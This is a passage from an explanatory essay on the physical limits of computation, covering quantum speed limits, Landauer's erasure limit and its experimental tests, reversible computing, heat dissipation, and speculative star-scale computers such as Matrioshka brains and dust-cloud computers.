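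His machine follows a design by the physicist Richard Feynman. It has a set of working qubits, or quantum bits, and a clock that records how many steps are complete. One fixed interaction moves the clock forward and carries out the matching step. The clock reading behaves like a particle moving along a line, with one position for each step. Jordan starts this particle as a broad wave, spread over about G positions, where G is the number of steps in the program. He adds idle steps at both ends so that the machine has done none of the program at the start and nearly all of it at the finish. The broad wave keeps overlapping with where it was a moment earlier, so the whole machine passes through about three orthogonal states, however long the program is.

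The energy of such a wave is proportional to 1/G², and the time it takes to travel the line is proportional to G². The machine therefore completes its G steps at a rate proportional to 1/G, and the rate per joule grows in proportion to G. A program a thousand times longer performs a thousand times more operations per second per joule. The steps stay in order even though low energy makes the timing of each one very uncertain, because the uncertainties are linked so that if one step is late, the rest are too.

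This doesn't give unlimited speed. Jordan's first machine slows down as the program grows, though its energy falls faster than its speed; a second version keeps a constant speed. Speeding up either one indefinitely would require ever stronger interactions between its parts. Jordan left open whether a machine could avoid this and whether his design could survive noise. He thought unlimited speed unlikely, because signals can't outrun light and there must be some limit to how densely qubits can be packed. In a solid with atoms 0.2 nanometres apart, light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms.

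The clock also takes up memory. The basic design needs about one clock qubit for every step, so one second of the ultimate laptop's work would take some 5 × 10^50 of them, far more than the laptop's whole memory. Jordan could cut that to a few times 10^25 by letting interactions involve six qubits at once, but he had no layout that kept those interactions short-range. So energy alone does not limit useful computation, but a machine that exploited the loophole would need extra memory.

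In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) objected that Jordan's construction simulates a circuit and is not a complete algorithm, so comparing its energy with a normal computer's may be unfair. But he agreed that the bound can be beaten and gave a simpler example. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s, and each 1 rotates a single particle's spin by a small angle, π/n. At the end, one measurement can rule out either 0 or n as the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. Each rotation is 1/n of a full flip, so with equally strong control fields it takes 1/n of the time. The task is very narrow, and small errors in the angle add up over a long string.

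The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepted Jordan's point that a realistic bound needs further assumptions about information density and signal speed. Reilly and Lloyd still use the original formula as a limit on operations, without discussing Jordan. They say that quantum computers reach the limit if E means the energy of the interactions that drive the gates. This reading of E is close to one of the assumptions Jordan thought might restore a bound.

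Recent research has mostly extended the speed limits to more realistic systems. *Quantum Speed Limits Based on the Sharma-Mittal Entropy* (2025) derives a limit that reduces to the standard ones under constant forces but otherwise depends strongly on how the system is driven. *Quantum speed limits based on quantifiers of quantum-state texture* (2026) gives minimum times for systems that leak energy or information into their surroundings, as real computers do. *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026) argues that no earlier bound is at once tight, widely applicable and easy to calculate, and proposes one that it claims is all three. These results do not establish how much useful computing can be done per joule.

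### Black holes as computers

According to Lloyd, one could use a black hole as a computer by encoding the program and data in the matter that forms it, waiting for it to evaporate and working out the answer from patterns in the Hawking radiation. Almost all of this is conjecture. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a real black hole. The scheme also requires the radiation to carry away the information that went in, which many physicists expect but can't prove without a quantum theory of gravity. Programming the black hole would also require knowing how it processes information.

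Twenty-five years later, Reilly and Lloyd were more pessimistic. A one-kilogram black hole performs up to 10^32 operations but can store only about 10^16 bits, so it would fill up with records of its errors unless fewer than about one in 10^16 operations failed. The requirement gets stricter as the hole gets heavier. Reading the answer may be just as hard. The first half of the radiation looks completely random, and the hole mixes its contents so thoroughly that unscrambling the rest could be like breaking a code. Reilly and Lloyd found it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone would do it.

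Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, are much more confident. They argue that a black hole can store more quantum information than any other object of the same size, so any sufficiently long-lived civilisation will end up computing with black holes. A qubit stored with energy ε takes at least ħ/ε to read back, so storage that uses less energy is slower to read. They expect civilisations to balance energy use against speed by making many microscopic black holes instead of a few large ones. Such holes would be hot and might give off detectable neutrinos and light.

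The conclusion assumes that the builder wants to minimise size. A builder short of matter would choose differently, because a one-kilogram black hole holds far fewer bits than a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so larger holes store more per kilogram, but by Lloyd's formula a hole has to weigh about 260,000 tonnes before it beats ordinary matter on that measure. A hole of that mass would be thousands of times smaller than a proton, and its builders would still need a way to read it.

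## The limits set by energy and heat

A computer that runs far below Lloyd's speed limits may still be impossible to build, because it has to get rid of its heat. Some of the heat comes from imperfect engineering and some from erasing information. The second kind has a minimum that depends only on temperature.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. It has two possible states, so by the formula S = k ln W its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 0 leaves one possible state, with an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T, which gives

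Q ≥ kT ln 2

| Temperature | Least heat per erased bit | Erasures per second for one watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 9.6 × 10^-21 J | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10^-23 J | 3.5 × 10^22 |

Ordinary logic erases information too. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and a machine that keeps only the output has lost the information about which. With random inputs, each AND loses about 1.2 bits. *Algorithmic Entropy and Landauer's Principle* quotes Lloyd's explanation of why this produces heat. The microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, meaning two different states never turn into the same state. The lost bit must therefore end up either in another memory cell or in the random motion of molecules.

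Refrigerating the memory doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing at 3 K takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but an ideal refrigerator that sheds its heat at 300 K has to release a hundred joules there for every joule it removes from the memory. The minimum therefore depends on the temperature at which the whole machine finally gives up its heat. In today's universe, that temperature can't passively fall below the 2.7 K of the background radiation, although a civilisation could wait for the radiation to cool.

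### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

The heat is so small that nobody tested the prediction directly for fifty years. Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in detail. They stored one bit in the position of a glass bead two microns wide, suspended in water. A laser beam that jumped rapidly between two points about a micron apart created two traps. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right, and an energy barrier of more than 8kT kept it in place. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2kT, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again.

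They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the drag force, averaging over a few hundred runs for each setting. Slower erasures released less heat. A fitted curve gave 0.72kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted 0.69kT, while a ten-second push released about 1.5kT. The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong trap, and the minimum heat is lower for an unreliable erasure, so they averaged only the successful runs as an approximation.

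Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided that approximation. They tracked a smaller particle with a camera and, a hundred times a second, used electrodes to apply the force that two real traps would have exerted. Their 13kT barrier was high enough for complete erasure, which required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't tilt the traps, so the particle could finish on either side. This erased nothing and required 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control matters most for computing because it shows that the heat comes from the erasure, not from handling the particle.

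In both experiments, some individual erasures released less heat than the limit, as *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) had predicted. Random jostling sometimes helps the bead across, but the limit applies to the average, so a computer performing trillions of erasures will still release at least that much heat per erasure overall.

Other groups have tested hardware closer to real computers. Hong, Lambson and Dhuey (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, got a result within two standard deviations of the limit. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came close to it with a tiny mechanical device. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, didn't reach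 the limit even when erasure was effectively infinitely slow, because a DRAM cell can't begin erasure in thermal equilibrium, as reaching the limit requires. A device's minimum energy use per erased bit can therefore be higher than Landauer's limit.

### Objections to the principle

A few philosophers and physicists remain sceptical of Landauer's principle. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton attacked its use against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work. The usual answer is that the demon must eventually erase its memory, which takes at least as much work as the temperature difference can provide. Earman and Norton replied that this argument proves nothing new if it assumes that the demon obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that the principle needs some other support if it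 doesn't. The physicist Charles Bennett conceded that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still explained where the demon has to expend energy. A computer designer can accept either view, because the limit holds as long as the second law does.

Norton also objected to the derivation because it assigns a cell an entropy of k ln 2 even though a cell that holds a 1 is in only one state. In his view, the standard proof wrongly groups cells with different contents and treats them as one cell moving between both values.

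The reply is that a reset has to work whatever value the cell holds. Bérut and colleagues knew where their bead started, but their procedure did not use that knowledge, so it had to bring two possible starting points to one end point. A machine with a record of the cell's value can use it to clear the cell without releasing the heat required by Landauer's limit. I find no conflict between this reply and Norton's point about single cells, because the entropy depends on the range of starting values the procedure must allow for.

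*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) argues that Landauer's principle follows rigorously from statistical physics and hardly needs experimental support. Experiments testing the principle rely on that theory, since they infer the heat from a particle's path instead of measuring it with a thermometer. Their heat figures also leave out the far greater energy that the lasers, cameras and computers use.

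### How far today's chips are from the limit

NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026-generation Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication in the number format that AI programs use. Dividing the power by the rate gives 7.1 × 10^-14 J per operation.

Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires a assumption about how many bits an operation erases. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per four-bit operation. (CMOS is the standard chip technology.) An ordinary chip discards the old value when a transistor switches, so each switch counts as one erasure in the table.

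| | 30 switches | 3,000 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit per operation at 300 K | 8.6 × 10^-20 J | 8.6 × 10^-18 J |
| Rubin data centre, energy per operation | 7.1 × 10^-14 J | 7.1 × 10^-14 J |
| Ratio | 830,000 | 8,300 |

The best AI hardware of 2026 is therefore roughly ten thousand to a million times above the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a similar range, 10^3 to 10^6, for a single gate. It also puts AI hardware 10^19 to 10^20 times above the limit per token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. The larger gap includes the trillion or so operations behind each token, so it reflects the whole method of producing text as well as the chips.

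NVIDIA's rate is also a peak that real programs rarely reach. At 16-bit precision, its figures imply 6 × 10^-13 J per operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^-12 J to allow for memory traffic, cooling and idle time.

Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. A transistor that used about kT of energy per switch would constantly flip by accident, and *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100kT, or about 144 times the Landauer limit. Much of the rest comes from moving data. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 J, sending one bit across a chip takes four times as much, and fetching one bit from main memory takes more than thirty times as much.

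Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually reach 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. This is about 340 times the efficiency of the Rubin data centre. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach that level in about 23 years. They would still use 25 to 2,500 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, and getting below the limit would take a different kind of computer.

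### Computing without erasing

The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything can avoid it. Each step must be reversible, which means that its output determines its input. The Toffoli gate can serve as a reversible replacement for AND. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

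A long program made of such gates fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would release as much heat as erasing them along the way. Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer first runs the program, keeping a record of every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is reversible because a known copy can be cancelled against its original. Finally, it runs the program backwards, undoing each recorded step until only the input and the answer remain. Erasing the answer later requires kT ln 2 of energy per bit, however many steps the computation took.

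Bennett's method for reversible computing doubles the running time and needs memory for the whole record of the computation. If a program takes 10^12 steps, uses a million bits of working memory, and adds one bit to the record at each step, the method takes 2 × 10^12 steps and about 10^12 bits of memory.

Checkpoints reduce the memory needed. The computer splits the program into 1,000 stages and, after each one, copies its full working memory and undoes the stage to clear the record. After copying the answer, it repeats the earlier stages to remove the checkpoints, making 1,999 passes in total. The run takes 4 × 10^12 steps, but the record and the checkpoints together need only 2 × 10^9 bits, 500 times less than without checkpoints. According to Sandberg, with enough levels of checkpoints the time stays proportional to the original time T, while the memory grows as T^a times the original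 memory. The designer can make a as small as they like, but a smaller a means more repeated work.

A second drawback of reversible computing is that its gates need extra circuitry, which makes chips larger and lengthens signal delays (Bradbury, 1999, *Reversible computing & MBrains*).

### Why slow steps waste less

A computer that erases no information avoids the Landauer heat loss but still loses energy to friction. The drag on a bead in water is proportional to its speed, so moving it a fixed distance in time τ wastes energy in proportion to 1/τ. Losses from electrical resistance scale the same way. A conventional chip charges a wire abruptly and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. If the chip instead raises the voltage steadily over a time τ, through a resistance R, it loses about CV² × RC/τ. Taking 100 times as long as RC, the circuit's natural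 response time, cuts the loss to about a fiftieth.

Running a device at half speed halves the heat per step and quarters the power. Two such devices do the work of the original using half the power. A builder with plenty of matter and little energy would make many slow processors.

Friction wastes more energy in some devices than in others. In *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, Dago and Bellon (2021) studied a vibrating cantilever with very little friction and found that the extra energy needed for fast erasure came mainly from the memory heating up. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) puts the minimum energy for fast erasure in such a device at kT, only 44 per cent above the Landauer limit.

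Steps that erase nothing can dissipate much less energy than the limit. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30kT lost only 0.01kT. Norton doubts that a whole computer could work this way. At the molecular scale, random motion can push any step backwards, and he argues that forcing each step to completion dissipates more than kT ln 2 whether or not it erases anything. Bennett answered that individual steps don't have to be final. A computer could move back and forth while a very weak force drove it forward on average, and it would waste less energy per step if it advanced more slowly. Norton disputes that such a machine is truly reversible. The one-bit tests don't settle this, because their energy figures leave out the equipment that controls the particle.

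Practical reversible chips are at an early stage. They need a power supply that takes back the charge from each wire and reuses it, and losses in that supply can cancel the energy savings. The start-up Vaire Computing planned a first prototype for 2025 that would recover energy from an arithmetic circuit, and a commercial AI processor for 2027. The Rubin chips that went into full production in 2026 are irreversible. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their forecast because these would require substantial hardware redesign.

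### What a reversible computer still has to erase

Error correction is irreversible because it turns many possible wrong states into one right state. Correcting a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the total depends on how often errors happen. Sandberg assumes that the chance of heat flipping a bit is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that protects it. A barrier of 10^-19 J, typical of a molecular bond, is 24kT at 300 K and 72kT at 100 K, so cooling the machine from 300 K to 100 K makes these errors about 10^21 times rarer. A higher barrier also makes them rarer, and a reversible machine can use one without losing more energy, because it recovers the energy after each step. Cosmic rays and faulty programs cause errors at any temperature, though, so correcting them produces some heat that further cooling can't eliminate.

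Handling new data also takes energy. A computer can reverse its own calculations but not a measurement of the outside world, so it must eventually erase the data or store it forever. At 300 K, erasing a trillion bits of sensor data every second takes a minimum of about 3 billionths of a watt. Sandberg expected such energy needs to be modest, and noted that a civilisation could avoid this one by ignoring the outside world.

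In his message, Bradbury also quotes Wei Dai, another contributor to the Extropians list, who suggested that the core of a large computer should never erase bits but should instead ship them to erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. A black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature below a ten-millionth of a kelvin, so erasing a bit there could in principle take tens of millions of times less energy than at 3 K. Bradbury liked the idea but expected it to be hard to carry out. The builders would also have to keep stray matter from falling into the hole and heating its surroundings.

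### Why a large computer has to spread out

A solid computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose a sphere of radius r produces P watts in every cubic metre. In a steady state, the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

(4/3)πr³P = 4πr²σT⁴

so r = 3σT⁴/P. Sandberg took 1,000 K as a rough maximum for molecular machinery. At that temperature, a sphere producing one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of 170 km, about the size of a large asteroid. If its parts fail at 600 K, the limit is 22 km.

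| Heat per cubic metre | Example | Greatest radius at 300 K | Greatest radius at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W | Sandberg's reference case | 1.4 km | 170 km |
| about 15,000 W | a human brain, 20 W in 1.3 litres | 9 cm | 11 m |
| 10^12 W | Drexler's mechanical logic at 1 GHz | 1.4 nm | 170 nm |

One watt per cubic metre is very little. In the last row, a sphere cooled only by its own thermal radiation would have to be smaller than a bacterium. Drexler wrote that a full cubic metre of his logic would produce more heat than any possible cooling system could remove, and Bradbury concluded that a cubic metre of such computronium could not run for long.

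The formula also understates the difficulty of cooling, because it assumes that heat reaches the surface easily. The centre of a solid ball is hotter than its surface by Pr²/6κ, where P is the heat produced per unit volume, r is the radius and κ is the material's thermal conductivity. For diamond, one of the best conductors of heat, κ is about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin. At one watt per cubic metre, a diamond ball only 3 km in radius would be about 700 K hotter at its centre. Anything larger needs coolant flowing through it, which takes up space and needs power for pumping. By Bradbury's account, Drexler's coolant would already move through a one-centimetre cube at close to the speed of sound. Pushing it harder would make the flow turbulent and waste more energy.

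The diamond sphere in Sandberg's strength calculation has a radius of 9,760 km. At 1,000 K, it could produce only 17 milliwatts of heat per cubic metre, even with perfect internal cooling. A computer of that size could withstand its own gravity, but it would have to be almost entirely reversible or mostly idle to avoid overheating.

Dividing the machine into smaller pieces gives it more surface from which to radiate heat. A million small spheres have a hundred times the area of one large sphere with the same total volume, and can radiate a hundred times as much heat if they are far enough apart not to warm each other. Thin sheets do better still, since a sheet one millimetre thick at 300 K can radiate more than 900,000 watts per cubic metre from its two faces. Sandberg suggested keeping the processors together and piping their heat to a ring of large radiator sails in orbit. The radiators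 would then make up much of the machine, and Bradbury thought the computers in such a design would probably weigh very little compared with their radiators and coolant.

The best temperature depends on which resource is scarce. A surface radiates heat in proportion to T⁴, and the energy needed for each erasure is proportional to T, so the number of erasures per square metre grows as T³. A machine with limited surface area can do 37 times as many erasures at 1,000 K as at 300 K, but it uses 3.3 times as much energy for each one. A machine with limited energy should run cold, which requires a much larger area and puts its parts further apart, so signals between them take longer. Light crosses a 170-km sphere in about a thousandth of a second but takes almost 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit.

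## Matrioshka brains: the design

Before the Matrioshka brain, people mostly imagined a giant computer as a Jupiter brain, a single computer the size of a planet. Its main advantage is quick communication, because light crosses a body as wide as Jupiter in about half a second.

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the Jupiter brain an obsolete concept. His first objection was that an object the size of Jupiter can't use all of a star's power without melting. The black-body law supports this. Jupiter has a surface area of about 6.1 × 10^16 square metres, so to radiate the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 W, each square metre would have to emit six billion watts. That requires a temperature of about 18,000 K, three times that of the Sun's surface. At 1,000 K, Sandberg's rough maximum for molecular machinery, a computer of that size could run on only about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's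 output.

His second objection was the power needed to pump coolant. In a message that December, Bradbury wrote that Drexler's one-centimetre cube of nanocomputer, which draws 100,000 W, would already use tens of per cent of its power for pumping. He expected a planet-sized version to use more than 99.999 per cent, but showed no calculation. He had also considered superfluid helium, which flows without friction, but thought it would work at planetary scale only at power levels far below the Sun's output.

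Builders could instead surround the star with many small Jupiter brains. But each one's waste heat would warm its neighbours, and Bradbury argued that the need for extra shielding and cooling would eventually outweigh the benefit of shorter delays. He thought a Jupiter brain might still be the fastest machine for a limited set of problems, provided a solar system held only a few such brains.

Bradbury set out his alternative in "Matrioshka Brains", a paper he worked on from 1997 to 2000. It was not peer reviewed, and he told one admirer that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. Its figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

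### One element

Bradbury's machine is a swarm of separate elements orbiting a star. Each element has a collector, a computer, coolant, a radiator and optical links. The collector faces the star and turns its light into electricity for the computer. The coolant carries the computer's heat to the radiator, which faces away from the star and emits it as infrared light. The optical links use lasers to exchange data with other elements.

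At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a one-square-metre collector receives 1,361 W. If it converts 30 per cent of that, the computer gets about 400 W, enough to run four cubic millimetres of computer at the power density of Drexler's cube. The radiator still has to shed all 1,361 W, because the energy the collector doesn't convert also becomes heat. Almost all of the element therefore consists of the collector and radiator.

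### The layers

Bradbury estimated that a single layer might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, and that the whole stack of nested layers could use 80 to 90 per cent. He put the resulting thought capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the entire human population. Later writers dispute whether the extra layers would increase the amount of computing.

Each layer has its own temperature, so each uses a different kind of computronium. Diamond, for instance, is an option only below about 1,275 K, so a layer closer to the star would need a material that tolerates more heat. Among present-day electronics, ordinary silicon chips fail at a few hundred degrees Celsius, while NASA engineers have run silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C for a year. Using many materials also helps a builder who wants to convert a whole solar system, because no single chemical element has to supply every layer.

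The coldest layers would use superconductors, which carry current without resistance. Bradbury assumed that superconductors must be kept colder than liquid nitrogen (77 K) and concluded that their radiators would have to lie beyond the orbits of the outer planets.

They have to be so far out because the same power passes through every layer, and a layer at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to radiate it. The table gives the size of a complete layer around the Sun that radiates only outward. The last column gives the mass per square metre if the builders put 10^26 kg, the mass Bradbury allows for the entire machine, into that layer alone.

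| Temperature | Radius (Earth's distance = 1) | Relative area | Material per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,275 K | 0.095 | 1 | 39 tonnes |
| 393 K | 1 | 110 | 360 kg |
| 77 K | 26 | 75,000 | 0.5 kg |
| 30 K | 170 | 3.3 million | 12 g |

At 1,275 K, material is no constraint. At 30 K, a single layer would use the whole budget and be about a sixth as heavy as office paper. Bradbury therefore thought the supply of matter for radiators limited how cold the machine could get. He expected old machines to be colder than young ones, because their owners would use the cold outer layers for long-term storage.

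### Materials and construction

Bradbury's mature machine uses about 10^26 W of power, roughly the output of a star, and 10^26 kg of matter. That is the mass of 17 Earths, but about 4 per cent of the mass of the Sun's planets. Most of the rest is hydrogen and helium, two poor building materials, in Jupiter and Saturn.

Construction starts with much less. Bradbury put the first collectors at about 10^21 kg, roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Spread over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would weigh 3.6 grams per square metre. A one-tonne seed factory that could copy itself would need sixty doublings to produce that much, taking five years at one doubling a month or sixty years at one a year. The collectors would then supply the power to take planets apart.

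Energy sets a minimum time for that. Pulling a uniform ball of mass M and radius R apart against its own gravity takes 3GM²/5R. Dividing by the Sun's full output gives these times:

| Planet | Mass | Least time |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 kg | 78 minutes |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 kg | 7 days |
| Neptune | 1.0 × 10^26 kg | 1.4 years |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 kg | 170 years |

Jupiter is denser towards its centre, which raises the time needed to dismantle it on sunlight alone to about 210 years. Dyson's figure of 800 years came from a rounder and higher estimate of the energy required. The common claim that it would take centuries is therefore right as a minimum. Fusion could supply the energy sooner, since fusing about two millionths of Jupiter's mass from hydrogen into helium would release enough.

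Heat makes the minimum very hard to approach, whatever the energy source. If a tenth of the energy ended up as heat on the planet and the machinery there could withstand 1,000 K, the work would have to take around two million years for Jupiter's surface to shed the heat. Radiators in orbit would shorten this, but they would have to be enormous to bring it down to centuries. The difficulty of shedding heat also rules out the Jupiter brain.

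The builders may not need Jupiter, though. Uranus and Neptune together weigh 1.9 × 10^26 kg and, according to most models, consist largely of water, other ices and rock. Taking both apart would require less energy than the Sun emits in two and a half years. Whether they hold enough of the right elements depends on what the computronium is made of.

### Signal delay

A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun is 3.0 × 10^11 metres across, so a message travelling at the speed of light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross it. Crossing the 77 K layer takes more than seven hours.

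The shell is 10,000 times as wide as Sandberg's 30,000 km limit for a humanlike mind running at human speed. A mind that used the whole shell for each thought would therefore think about 10,000 times more slowly than a person, and a one-second thought would take almost three hours. A mind inside one element, or a cluster of neighbouring ones, would not have this problem. The machine would suit a large population of separate minds, or a calculation that can be split into pieces, much better than a single mind spread across the shell.

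Bradbury agreed that growth brings diminishing returns. He suggested that how much slowness a mind could tolerate would depend on how fast it had to think to survive in its surroundings and to keep up with its peers. A solitary superintelligence would have no peers to keep up with, and the universe changes very slowly compared with such a mind. It could even suspend itself for long periods and use energy only to repair damage.

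Bradbury's design also reduces delay by having elements send most of their messages inward, where the distances are shorter. They send most of their heat outward. For problems that depend more on communication than on raw computing, Bradbury thought a cluster of cold superconducting planetoids might do better, although it would have to run on much less power. He took this option seriously because the human brain's structure suggests that communication may matter more than computation.

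### Can a rigid shell stay in place?

Unlike a solid shell, a swarm doesn't drift into its star or buckle. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found that a solid shell can avoid the drift if it surrounds the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. The body inside exerts no net pull on the shell, but the larger body pulls on both, so the shell and the smaller body can travel around the larger one together. If the smaller body has less than a ninth of the pair's total mass, a slight nudge makes the shell wobble around its position instead of drifting away. A shell around the larger body is always unstable.

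Nested shells would be stable under the same condition, provided they are light enough for their own gravity not to matter. But this exception would provide little power, because the shells would have to surround the dimmer star and leave the brighter one uncovered. A companion to the Sun would need to have less than an eighth of the Sun's mass. Proxima Centauri, which has about that mass, gives off roughly a six-hundredth of the Sun's light.

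The stability result does not cover buckling. McInnes speculates that a shell full of sensors and actuators could suppress it, since warning signals could travel at the speed of light, while a dent spreads only at the much lower speed of sound in the material. Even without buckling, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to be about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene.

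### Collisions in the swarm

The elements of a swarm can hit each other. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how soon this would happen if nobody steered them. For a thick swarm with random orbits, the average time before an element is hit is roughly

t ≈ P/2πF

where P is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. A full swarm at the Earth's distance has P = 1 year and F = 1, so each element could expect a collision within about two months. A swarm that blocked only 1 per cent of the light would have about 16 years.

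The debris makes the problem much worse. Elements on random orbits collide at about 30 km per second, so with the material strength Lacki assumes, a fragment can shatter something 4,000 times its mass. In his simulations, the first collisions produce mostly fine debris, too small to destroy a whole element. This debris gouges larger chunks out of the elements it hits, and some of those chunks are big enough to shatter other elements. Once this process starts, the full swarm lasts about two days. The model treats the swarm as uniform and gives every object the same strength, so the figure is only rough, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for an unguided swarm to be durable.

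Lacki considers how builders might arrange the orbits, since they would not choose random ones. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, however they are tilted. The safest arrangement therefore gives each belt of elements its own distance from the star and changes the tilt only slightly from one belt to the next, so that elements from neighbouring belts meet at low speed if they stray into each other's path. This leaves most of the space in the swarm empty, which limits how many belts will fit. A denser swarm would have to time its crossings so that the elements of one belt pass through the gaps in another, and every element would need working engines and navigation for as long as the swarm existed.

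Even a well-ordered swarm would gradually become disordered. The planets' gravity pulls on the belts and, through the Lidov–Kozai effect, can turn steeply tilted circular orbits into elongated ones that cross. Jupiter acts on orbits at the Earth's distance over about 150,000 years, and Lacki expects planets like Jupiter and Saturn to destabilise a swarm within a few million years.

Using up the planets would end that disturbance, but it would move their mass into the swarm, whose belts pull on each other. By Lacki's formula, the time before this pull disturbs the orbits much, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, is 330,000 years divided by the swarm's mass in Earths. Bradbury's first collectors are so light that they would have about two billion years. The mature machine's 17 Earths would have about 20,000 years if they all orbited at that distance. Spreading the mass over more distant layers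 would lengthen this.

A working Matrioshka brain could steer, so none of this makes one impossible. But it would need steering and repair for as long as it existed. If its owners died out or lost interest, it would probably not survive for long compared with the life of a star.

### Computers made of dust

The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with two colleagues, have proposed a machine that would not require dismantled planets or stable orbits. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes their working paper, which Laughlin intended to leave as a discussion paper. They begin by noting that, on present trends, in about a century computing would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface provides. They then ask where a far more advanced civilisation might find more energy.

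The paper proposes using a star near the end of its life. A star of up to about nine times the Sun's mass eventually swells into an asymptotic giant branch star, which sheds its outer layers in a wind. As the wind cools, graphite and silicate grains condense in it. The star thus supplies both power and raw material, and its wind carries the material to roughly the right place. Tiny machines would assemble the grains into computing devices, which would communicate at wavelengths of about a millimetre or less, to which the cloud is nearly transparent. The paper calls the result a "black cloud", after Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel about an intelligent cloud of gas and dust.

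Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the cloud's best size as about 220 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, at a temperature of 150 to 200 K. The devices would together weigh about as much as the Earth and could process at most 3 × 10^50 bits per second. That is about 2,000 times the rate the Landauer limit allows for an irreversible computer that radiates the Sun's entire output at 300 K. If 220 is the cloud's radius, a signal takes about 61 hours to cross it, so the cloud would suit a single mind even less than Bradbury's shells.

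The wind that builds the cloud also carries it away, so the owners would have to rebuild the machine about every 300 years. The star's dusty phase lasts only around 10,000 years. Over that period, the cloud's processing rate multiplied by its running time would come to about 3 × 10^54 bit-years per second. A computer that ran on the Sun at the Landauer limit for another five billion years would process about 200 times as much. The cloud would suit a civilisation that wanted computing power quickly, or one that already had such a star nearby. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that no society would delay its growth until its own star reached this stage when it could build a swarm from its planets much earlier.

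The proposal also leaves open how the dust would be organised into a working computer and stay that way as it streamed outward. It does make a testable prediction. According to Centauri Dreams, the cloud would glow almost like a perfect black body at a single temperature, whereas natural dust clouds usually contain a mixture of temperatures and so emit a wider range of wavelengths. Laughlin, Adams and their colleagues counted about 200 objects with the right basic characteristics in the WISE infrared satellite's catalogue. They also suggested looking for nanoscale transistors in carbon-rich meteorites, which preserve dust that ancient stars shed before the Sun formed.

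## Whether nested shells compute more than one

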